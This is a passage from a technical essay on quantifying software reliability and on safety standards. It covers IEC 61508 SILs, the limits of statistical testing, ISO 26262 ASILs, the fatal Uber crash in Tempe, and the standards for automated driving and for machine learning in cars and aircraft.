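e^(−rt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ (ln 20) / r ≈ 3 / r

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The table shows how much failure-free operation one copy of the program needs to reach the easier end of each SIL at 95% confidence. The last column is for functions that act only on demand, where the same formula gives a number of demands.

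| Target | Failure rate per hour | Hours without failure | Years | Demands without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 | 30,000 |
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner system | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 | |

Running copies of the program in parallel makes the test practical only at the lower SILs. A hundred copies would finish the SIL 1 test in about four months, but the SIL 4 test would still take 342 years. A single failure raises the total from 3/r hours to about 4.7/r, provided the developers leave the program unchanged. If they fix the fault, they have a new program and must restart the test.

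The formula ignores what is inside the program, so it would apply equally to an AI agent. But it is valid only under certain conditions:

- Each kind of input comes up as often in the test as it will in service.
- Every trial is independent of the earlier ones and has the same chance of failure.
- Nobody changes the software or the conditions in which it runs.
- The testers notice every failure.

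Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software rarely meets these conditions. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run without trouble for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020. They call the usual statistical model "fundamentally flawed". Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that leaving some of the dates on which the system will run out of the tests is a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. Ladkin (2022) likewise says in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the examples break the model's rules.

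That answer is fair for dates, which any tester can think of, but it works less well for dependencies that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 examined whether other evidence could make up for the missing test hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a 10-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before it failed, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before the first failure.

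Even if a program improves as developers fix it, finding enough faults to reach the flight target can take far too long. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because faults that rarely cause failures take longer to find.

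In some systems, separately written versions of a program vote on the answer. If three versions each fail on one run in a million, independently of one another, two or more will fail together on only about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would allow. A test without any simultaneous failures would not prove independence either, because if they happen once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal one.

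Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much a tester's earlier beliefs about a program can contribute. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing should give it this probability of lasting another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore justify an even bet on another thousand. In one of their examples, a tester who needs an even bet on a million hours after the same thousand-hour test must already give the program a 46% chance of lasting that long beforehand. The test raises that figure by only four percentage points.

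So nearly all the confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the developers' record. If a method has succeeded on every one of n projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh program falls short. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the earlier programs reached the required reliability, and few developers have the data to show that. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers who managed to build such a system would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

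### Proven in use

IEC 61508 allows developers to justify using existing software by its operating history, an argument known as "proven in use". This seems to avoid the limits of testing, because a popular product can accumulate millions of hours of use in a few months.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a company wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system that has 100 million hours of operation without a failure of that function. This is over three times what the table above requires, but the hours count only if the new application will produce the same distribution of inputs as the old ones. For an operating system, everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown counts as one input, and hardly any such sequence happens twice. They call it "a mystery" how anyone could demonstrate in practice that the two distributions match.

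Close similarity between the new plant's inputs and the operating history is not enough either. Some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs, and the supplier's operating records usually omit that combination. If it occasionally occurs in the new plant, the safety function will fail, even though every other input matches the history.

Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, wanted to abolish the "proven in use" argument. Under this proposal, a company that chose an off-the-shelf component without a proof or statistical evidence for the component's new setting would be strictly liable for any resulting accident.

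### Do the techniques deliver the failure rate?

Thomas also wanted to abolish SILs. He argued that developers cannot show they have met the target rates, so they concentrate on satisfying the tables, and safety suffers. He thought the methods that actually reduce defects also save money, so he saw no reason to reserve them for the higher levels. Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, agrees that good software practice is the same at every level and calls the tables misleading.

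Both criticisms stem from the lack of a demonstrated link between the techniques and the failure rates. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, points out that software quality depends on how well people apply a technique as well as on whether they apply it. He imagines a company that gives a summer intern the job of proving that a design meets its requirements. The company can say that it used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements or checked a design that differs from the product's.

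Thomas cites an analysis of avionics code written to Levels A and B of DO-178B, which found no significant difference in defect rates between the levels. This is weak evidence against SILs. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, so we shouldn't expect a large difference, and we can infer little from the comparison about SIL 1 and SIL 4. The worst defect rates in the same analysis were in C, at one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, compared with one in 250 lines in SPARK. Thomas co-founded Praxis, which worked with SPARK, but if the figures are right, at least one kind of technique in the tables may make a real difference, namely restricting the language.

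Bishop has more direct evidence, from a program of 200,000 lines that its developers wrote using a SIL 1 process. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when final testing began. If N faults remain, the developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, and testing lasts T hours under realistic conditions, then the failure rate afterwards is at most:

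N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718

Final testing lasted 1,060 hours, so in the worst case the program would fail dangerously once in 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most favourable estimate was 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, about a seventh of what SIL 1 requires. The system was acceptable only because other protection could keep a software failure from causing an accident.

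This was a single anonymous project, although Bishop says its figures were fairly typical of SIL 1 work. It also shows a problem with the tables, which don't adjust for a program's size. Bishop calculates that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about a 1 in 20 chance of a dangerous fault, which would be good enough for SIL 1 after 10,000 hours of testing.

### Rigour without a rate

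Defenders of graded techniques can reply that a level shows how much care a function deserves, given what could happen if it fails, and was never meant to predict a failure rate. DO-178C uses levels this way and sets no target failure rate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives a practical reason for leaving the numbers out of standards: engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but probably not in all.

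Bishop's formula partly supports this defence. For the same amount of testing, each step up in SIL requires a tenfold reduction in dangerous faults, so demanding more rigour makes sense even if nobody knows how large a reduction the extra techniques bring. Ladkin, despite his objections, accepts that engineers need a way to mark how critical a component is and that SILs provide one.

Daniels and Tudor, who work in software assurance, appeal to the airliner safety record, as the DO-178C committee had done. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is impressive but point out that appealing to it is itself a loose statistical argument. To make the argument properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most airliner systems achieved the 10⁻⁹ target and that following DO-178 was the reason. The record also accumulated after the aircraft entered service, and a regulator has to decide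 before then.

Treating the level as a measure of rigour works well enough for deciding which software deserves the most attention, but not when an engineer needs a failure rate. The owner of the pressure vessel described earlier needed a trip that fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands. If the trip runs on software, and SIL 3 means only that the programmers were careful, the owner doesn't know how often the vessel will rupture. Bishop calls it an abuse of the standard to claim a failure rate because the developers followed the tables. The mistake is easy to make because IEC uses the same label for the rate and for the techniques, and Bishop proposed a separate name for the software level.

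IEC has at least become more specific about what some techniques can show. Its technical specification on mathematical and logical techniques for software (IEC, 2024) has an annex on the properties that particular techniques assure.

### Asking less of the software

Designers can also arrange a plant so that its safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. By 1991, draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors ruled out assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. At Sizewell B, the main protection software was allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands because it had a hard-wired backup system. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target. Showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, which is feasible if testers can simulate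 the demands.

Littlewood and Rushby, whose work Ladkin summarises in his 2011 paper, showed how a second channel can support a stronger claim. The first channel does the complicated work, and testing shows that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second is a simple program that only brings the system to a safe state, and reviewers judge that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains any fault at all. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs would be wrong, because an input that defeats one may well defeat the other. But the second figure here is the chance that the program is imperfect, which does not vary with the input, so engineers can multiply the two. They then add an allowance for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. With an allowance of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a dangerous failure is about:

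10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Most of that total is the allowance for shared mistakes, which nobody measured. Ladkin took the figure from the British nuclear industry, where it is the lowest that anyone may claim.

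## Cars: ISO 26262 and the standards for automated driving

Carmakers had no functional safety standard of their own when IEC 61508 came out. German manufacturers and suppliers started work on a replacement instead of using it directly, and this became ISO 26262 in 2011. It covers harm from electronic systems that malfunction. With automated driving, it became clear that a car can kill someone while every part works as designed, and since 2019 standards bodies have published several more documents to cover such cases.

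### Why IEC 61508 did not fit

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline to the first edition of ISO 26262, explains why IEC 61508 fits cars poorly. IEC 61508 assumes a plant with a control system, to which engineers add safety functions to reduce risk. In a car, the control system and the safety functions often can't be separated, because the brakes and steering are themselves controls and the car is safe only if they behave properly.

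IEC 61508 also suits systems built once or in small numbers. Plant engineers validate such a system on site after installing it, but a carmaker has to finish validation before mass production starts. IEC 61508 has no requirements for production or for dividing safety work among a chain of suppliers. ISO 26262 covers both, and it requires a carmaker and its supplier to draw up an agreement on who does which safety work.

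The last difficulty was that IEC 61508 has no compulsory scheme for classifying hazards. Carmakers wanted one that took into account that a fault in a car often hurts nobody, because the road is empty or the driver keeps control.

### From a German working group to ISO

The German car industry took notice of IEC 61508 in 2001, when it became a German standard. Ross (2016), in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, reports that letters between the carmakers' association and the association of TÜV inspection companies led to a working group of manufacturers and suppliers. Ross joined the group in 2004 through a job at the brake maker Continental Teves. That year the group outlined the structure of a standard and contacted committees in other countries. It worked out many of the details with the French.

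ISO's working group first met in Berlin in the autumn of 2005. France and Germany sent the largest delegations, and others came from Japan, the United States, Sweden and Britain. People still called the draft the "FAKRA-Norm", after the German committee it came from. The Japan Automobile Research Institute, which had studied functional safety for its government since the 1990s, began work on the ISO text the same year, according to its *Joint research activity for ISO 26262*.

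Ross recalls that everyone wanted a lean standard, but ISO 26262 ended up with ten parts and, by Ross's count, about 1,000 requirements. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262* counts 519 requirements in Parts 2 to 9, along with 118 documents and other work products. Much of the wording was a compromise. ISO published the text only in English, without the usual French version, because the two languages use some of the terms differently. Japanese translators had only one word for verification, analysis, investigation and validation.

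The first edition of ISO 26262 came out in November 2011 and covered passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second, from December 2018, covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds and adds parts on semiconductors and motorcycles. In July 2024 ISO listed Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) as due for revision.

### Deriving an ASIL

ISO 26262 starts from hazards rather than safety functions. For each hazard, engineers write a safety goal and give it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the people involved could avoid the harm.

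| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers would avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% would |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% would |
| 4 | | Over 10% of driving time | |

Each factor also has a class 0, which means that the hazard needs no ASIL. ISO gives the level for every combination in a table, but adding up the class numbers produces the same answer:

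S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A

A total of 6 or less gives "QM", which stands for quality management and means that ordinary quality procedures are enough.

Suppose an emergency braking system brakes a car fully on a motorway for no reason. The car is travelling at 130 km/h, and another is following one second behind, a gap of 36 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, at 9 metres per second squared. By then the first car has slowed by 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 metres per second, so the second car hits it at a relative speed of about 49 km/h. Other cars may then run into them at higher speeds.

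People could die, so the severity is S3. Many cars spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The driver of the braking car can do little, and many drivers following that closely could not stop in time, so the controllability is C3. These three ratings add up to 10, so the safety goal (no full braking without an obstacle) gets ASIL D.

The result depends on judgement. An engineer who thought that nine in ten following drivers would avoid a crash would choose C2 and arrive at ASIL C. An engineer who decided that the relevant situation was a motorway with another car close behind, and that this made up less than 10% of driving time, would also arrive at ASIL C. ISO 26262 forbids companies to lower an ASIL by dividing situations too finely, but deciding what is too fine also takes judgement. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification*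 (2018) offers a common method, with example results, for systems that control a car's motion.

*Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a study for the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows how much exposure and controllability can lower the rating of a severe hazard. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front. On a tightly curved exit ramp, its radar may stop detecting that car, and the driver may run into it. The hazard's severity is S3, but the exposure for exit ramps is E2, and the standard's examples suggest a controllability of C0 or C1 when a driver assistance system is unavailable, so the result is QM. The final ASIL could still be higher, because companies must use the worst situation they find.

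Van Eikema Hommes saw no evidence for such a favourable controllability rating. Testing how drivers respond takes many people and a nearly finished design, but engineers set the ASIL at the start. Boeing made the same kind of estimate for MCAS when it assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Van Eikema Hommes suggested using severity alone where good data are missing, as DO-178C does for software. Some in the industry object to the cost, because many more systems would need the strictest treatment.

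### Splitting a requirement between independent parts

ASIL D work is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers use ASIL decomposition, which divides a requirement between two parts if either one alone would prevent the hazard. For the braking system, they could require both a radar channel and a camera channel to report an obstacle before the car brakes fully. Each channel could then meet ASIL B. Alternatively, one could meet C and the other A, or one D and the other QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4, the two levels always add up to the original.

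Engineers write the reduced level as "ASIL B(D)" to record the original level. They still have to integrate and test the two channels together to ASIL D, and to show that the channels are independent enough, because a shared power supply, a shared processor or the same mistaken requirement could make both report an obstacle that isn't there. Adding the levels is a convention and does not show that two ASIL B programs are as reliable as one ASIL D program. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a reason for caution.

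Requiring both channels to agree makes false braking rarer but makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle. This trade-off is acceptable while a driver is watching the road and can brake. Without a driver, a missed obstacle is rated C3 for controllability, and preventing either kind of error may require ASIL D.

### Who checks

The carmaker appoints the people who judge whether a system is safe enough. Their functional safety assessment covers the safety measures, the documents and how the company followed its processes. They can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The assessment is compulsory for ASIL C and D. At ASIL B a company may omit it or do it less rigorously, and at ASIL A the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. Some reviews, such as the review of the hazard analysis, are compulsory at every level.

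For ASIL D, the assessors must be independent of the department that did the work with respect to management, resources and authority to release the product, but they can work for the same company. Many carmakers and suppliers hire a TÜV firm or another outside assessor, although ISO 26262 does not require it. Van Eikema Hommes would rather rely on good engineering by the development team, and doubts that more independence would help much because people who have never worked on a system may miss its faults. The 737 MAX is evidence against relying on the development team alone, but it also supports the point about expertise, because the FAA had too few experienced engineers on the project.

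The company must also produce a safety case. ISO warns that people often neglect the argument and supply many pages of evidence without explaining how the evidence relates to the safety goals. This mistake is easy to make under ISO 26262 because most of its clauses prescribe steps in a process. Chowdhury and colleagues, some of them at a Toyota research centre, worked out how to turn those steps into claims, much as Holloway and Graydon did for DO-178C. For example, the instruction to estimate severity, exposure and controllability becomes three claims, one for each estimate, that the estimate is correct. Together, these support the claim that the ASIL is correct.

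Automotive IQ's *Car safety* notes that no government has required companies to implement ISO 26262. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, most of which set performance tests and do not cover how a company develops its software. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, and UN regulations on braking and steering require makers to explain the safety concept of their electronic controls. But the strongest pressure to follow the standard probably comes from customers and courts. A German legal analysis published by IQPC, a conference organiser, argues that companies must comply in practice because ISO 26262 is so widely used, and Automotive IQ's *Keeping up with design* reports that lawyers treat it as the technical reference in disputes.

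### Harm with nothing broken

The cruise control on the exit ramp had no fault, but its radar could not reach far enough round a bend. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and excludes a system's "nominal performance", meaning how well it does its job when it is working properly. Van Eikema Hommes warned in 2016 that this definition could miss cases where no part fails.

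On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental automated car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in November 2019.

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The car was travelling at about 44 mph and could have stopped within roughly 30 metres by braking hard. But the software classified Herzberg first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not allow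 for pedestrians away from a crossing.

The software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, the same hazard rated ASIL D above. They had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while their system was driving, so the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them.

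The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator looking at a phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to deal with operators who became complacent. Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its test programme and had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one.

No sensor or computer had failed. As with the A320 at Warsaw, the software did what its designers had specified, but the specification left out something that happens in the real world. Even a perfect specification might not have been enough here, because the software also had trouble recognising what its sensors had detected.

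### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

ISO had already begun a standard for this kind of harm, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO published it in 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that takes less time to approve, and in 2022 as a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard deals with two kinds of insufficiency. A sensor or algorithm may not perform well enough, or the specification may be incomplete. Either can lead to harm when the car meets a triggering condition, such as low sun shining into a camera. The standard also covers misuse that a company could foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

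ISO 21448 sorts everything the car might encounter into four groups:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | The car handles it, and tests confirm this | The car would handle it, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | Developers must fix it or show that the remaining risk is acceptable | Developers must search for it |

The aim is to make both unsafe groups small enough. Suppose developers have never considered a person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road. If the car would hit that person, the scenario is unknown and unsafe. If they find it by analysing accident records, generating random scenarios in simulation or driving for a long time on real roads, it becomes known and unsafe. They can then add a better sensor, retrain the software or lower the car's speed at night, and repeat the test. Once the car reliably stops, the scenario is known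 and safe.

Developers can also remove a scenario by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. The first version of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which took effect in 2021, allowed these systems to drive only at speeds up to 60 km/h and only on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A car that stays within those limits should hardly ever meet someone pushing a bicycle. But the restriction works only if the car can detect when it is leaving the domain and can stop safely or hand over to a driver in time.

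Nobody can count the unknown unsafe scenarios, so developers estimate the risk from how often testing turns up new ones. This has the same limits as testing software for a low failure rate. American roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2018. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car has a lower death rate, a developer would need to drive it about 3 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁸), or 270 million, miles without a death. Most developers therefore also use simulation and tests of chosen scenarios, and they need evidence that their simulator resembles real driving.

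ISO 21448 would have directed Uber's engineers towards the problem at Tempe, since pedestrians who cross outside marked crossings appear in any set of accident records. But the standard is voluntary, like ISO 26262, and would not have helped a company that skipped the analysis.

### UL 4600: a safety case without a driver

UL 4600 came from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its main author was Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. A small team from UL and Edge Case Research, a company Koopman co-founded, wrote a draft before a larger voting panel first met in June 2019. The panel included developers of automated vehicles, suppliers, insurers and government agencies. UL published the standard in April 2020, less than a year after that meeting. ISO 26262 took six years from the first ISO meeting to publication, though it had to satisfy national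 delegations and covered the whole development process.

UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and everything it depends on, including maintenance and remote support. It contains long lists of topics the case must address and of mistakes developers have made before, but it does not prescribe techniques or set a pass mark, such as a number of test miles. A company can sometimes dismiss a topic as irrelevant, but must give a reason. An independent assessor then checks the case. The company must also define measurements that would show that a claim in the case was wrong, and keep collecting them once the vehicles are on the road.

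UL's lists are a compromise between prescribing methods and leaving the choice open, both of which Britain's Ministry of Defence tried. They give developers and assessors a common starting point and prompt developers to look for reasons why a vehicle might be unsafe, a step neglected in the Nimrod safety case. But a company could still work through the lists just to complete the paperwork, and an assessor who finds the safety case complete has not shown that the car drives well.

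### Salay and colleagues on machine learning

Neither ISO 26262 nor the first version of ISO 21448 gave much guidance on components that learn from data. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined what would have to change in the 2011 edition. The basic obstacle was that ISO 26262 expects developers to specify a component's behaviour completely and then check each stage of the design against the previous one. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian. A set of training images can stand in for one, but it is always incomplete and may contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

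They did not think this disqualified machine learning, since it may be the only way to build such a function. They suggested requiring partial specifications where possible. For instance, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, developers can filter out any taller detection as false. They also wanted requirements for the data, but doubted that better data alone would ever reduce the error rate enough for the higher ASILs. For those levels, they proposed backup measures, such as two recognisers trained on different data that raise an alarm when they disagree.

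They then examined the 75 software techniques in Part 6. Of the 34 that apply to individual components, about 40% had no meaning for a trained model, such as the rule against reusing a variable name. Others carried over unchanged, including fault injection, in which testers deliberately introduce errors, and tests at the limits of the permitted inputs. Some, such as having a colleague walk through the code, needed adapting. Salay and colleagues proposed stating the purpose of each technique so that developers of other kinds of software could find an equivalent. In a follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay's group adapted Part 6 requirement by requirement for models trained on labelled examples.

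They also advised ISO not to encourage end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network has no stable components to specify and check, and retraining can completely rearrange its internal structure. Some developers have since adopted this design. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), co-written by an engineer from the end-to-end driving company Wayve, accepts that developers of these systems cannot rely on standards alone and proposes a detailed safety case instead.

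### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024, seven years after Salay and colleagues' analysis. A month earlier, in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) had found that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in how they dealt with data and the period after release. They also pointed out that validating a general-purpose model is of little use if a developer then fine-tunes it for a particular task, which changes its behaviour.

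ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both gaps. Engineers first derive safety requirements for the vehicle function under ISO 26262, and under ISO 21448 if the function uses complex sensors such as cameras. They allocate some of these requirements to the AI system and turn them into requirements for the model and its data. The developers must then justify the choice of data, check its quality and coverage, test the model, analyse the causes of its errors and monitor it in use. If the model can't meet a requirement, the engineers go back a stage and may have to restrict the operating conditions or give part of the job to another component.

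ISO/PAS 8800 applies to any road vehicle, including cars with drivers, but it covers only the AI and relies on other ISO standards for the rest. UL 4600 covers a whole driverless vehicle, including parts that contain no AI. ISO/PAS 8800 gives more guidance on how to organise the work, whereas UL 4600 sets out what the developer's safety argument has to address. A company building a driverless car could use both. ISO has also published ISO/TS 5083, which Chen and colleagues describe as an overall safety framework for automated driving that draws on the other ISO documents.

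### A battery-charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE tried out ISO/PAS 8800 on a neural network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. They added a simple monitor without AI that checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. The monitor falls under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800.

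They then tested how the network, which other researchers had trained, responds to faulty inputs. The network takes in voltage, current and temperature, each scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as a 64-bit number. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with the original ones.

Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by faults in current and then temperature. The size of the error in the data was a poor guide to the error in the estimate. Fixing bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most, but the estimates based on it changed the least. The effects also depended on the state of the battery. Fixing the eleventh bit of the voltage at 1 had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, and then it caused a large error in the estimate.

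The storage format explains the delay. The eleventh bit is already 1 for any value from 0.5 up to 1, so the fault has no effect on a high voltage. Below 0.5 the bit should be 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the value by four, turning 0.4 into 1.6, for example. A test on a well-charged battery would have missed the problem. A check that rejects inputs above 1 would catch this fault, but it would miss a fault that lowers a reading within the permitted range.

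The experiments support the case for a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues have not yet tested theirs. The experiments also used only one type of fault, and the network's training data came from six discharge cycles and included no charging, which is when overcharging happens. The function is an easy case for ISO/PAS 8800 because it has three inputs and one output, engineers can measure the right answer, and a few lines of ordinary code can recognise the worst outcome, none of which is true of pedestrian recognition.

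## Machine learning in aircraft and industrial safety functions

Aviation and industrial equipment do not yet have an equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles published in December 2024. A joint committee has been working on one for aviation since 2019. For industrial equipment, ISO and IEC published a technical report in January 2024, and a working group is now turning it into requirements.

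### Why the aviation standards do not fit

The aviation committee combines SAE International's G-34 group with EUROCAE's WG-114. Its members come from industry, universities and the aviation authorities. Its first publication, a "statement of concerns" titled *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), assessed whether existing aerospace standards were compatible with the way developers build machine learning.

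The committee summarised the problem in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a later SAE International and EUROCAE presentation to the FAA. Existing standards were written for software that people design from written requirements, in a form others can understand, with source code that traces back to those requirements. In machine learning, developers begin with data, and training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that nobody can trace individually to a requirement.

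Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that structural coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, which would not show whether the network can recognise a runway in haze. MC/DC adds little, because the code that runs a network is mostly multiplication and addition and contains few decisions.

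The committee's second publication, in December 2024, was a 25-page taxonomy of AI terms. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) says the taxonomy is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. Those belong in the main document, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.

### Four target dates

When the taxonomy came out, EUROCAE (2024) quoted an SAE director who expected the committee to finalise the main document, ED-324, in 2025. By mid-2025 EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025, but in August the committee gave the FAA a date of June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

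The delay is partly due to the about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE does not expect the supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning until June 2027.

The committee has also limited the first issue to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answers, and to models that stop learning before they enter service. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and any model that keeps adapting in flight. The first issue also excludes functions at development assurance levels A and B, because the members could not agree on guidance for them. It does not cover human factors or information security.

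### From the operating domain to the aircraft

Our example is a camera system that finds the runway during an approach and shows pilots where the runway is. We assume that a failure would be classed as major, so the system is Level C. The steps below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the draft and of EASA's similar guidance.

Engineers first define the operating domain. For the camera, this might be daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, paved runways and a normal angle of approach. They then write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", which is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. One requirement might be that the constituent finds the runway in at least 97% of images.

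The data must also be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the whole domain. If the engineers divide light, visibility, runway surface, weather and approach angle into four bands each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A collection of 100,000 images would average about 98 per combination, but it might include none of a wet runway in low sun. The engineers must find such gaps and either fill them or narrow the domain.

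Developers divide the images into three sets. They use the first to train the model and the second to compare versions and adjust the design, and they keep the third for the final test. They train the model on the ground, usually on much more powerful computers than an aircraft carries.

The developers then freeze the model by recording its exact weights and putting them under configuration control. Any later change creates a new version that needs assessment. From this point, the committee treats the model like other software, which is qualified if and only if it is correct.

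Verification has to show that the model generalises, meaning that it also works on images it has not seen before. EASA asks for a numerical limit on how much worse it could perform on them. A simple one comes from the final test. If the model fails on a proportion p of n independent test images, then with 95% confidence its failure rate on new images of the same kind is below:

p + √(ln 20 / 2n)

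With 10,000 test images and 1% failures, the limit is 1% + 1.2% = 2.2%, which meets the requirement. If the developers had used the same images to pick the best of 100 models, they would have to replace 20 with 2,000 in the formula to allow for luck, and the margin would grow from 1.2% to 1.9%. This is why they keep the third set separate. The formula also assumes that the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will see, which is the hardest assumption to establish.

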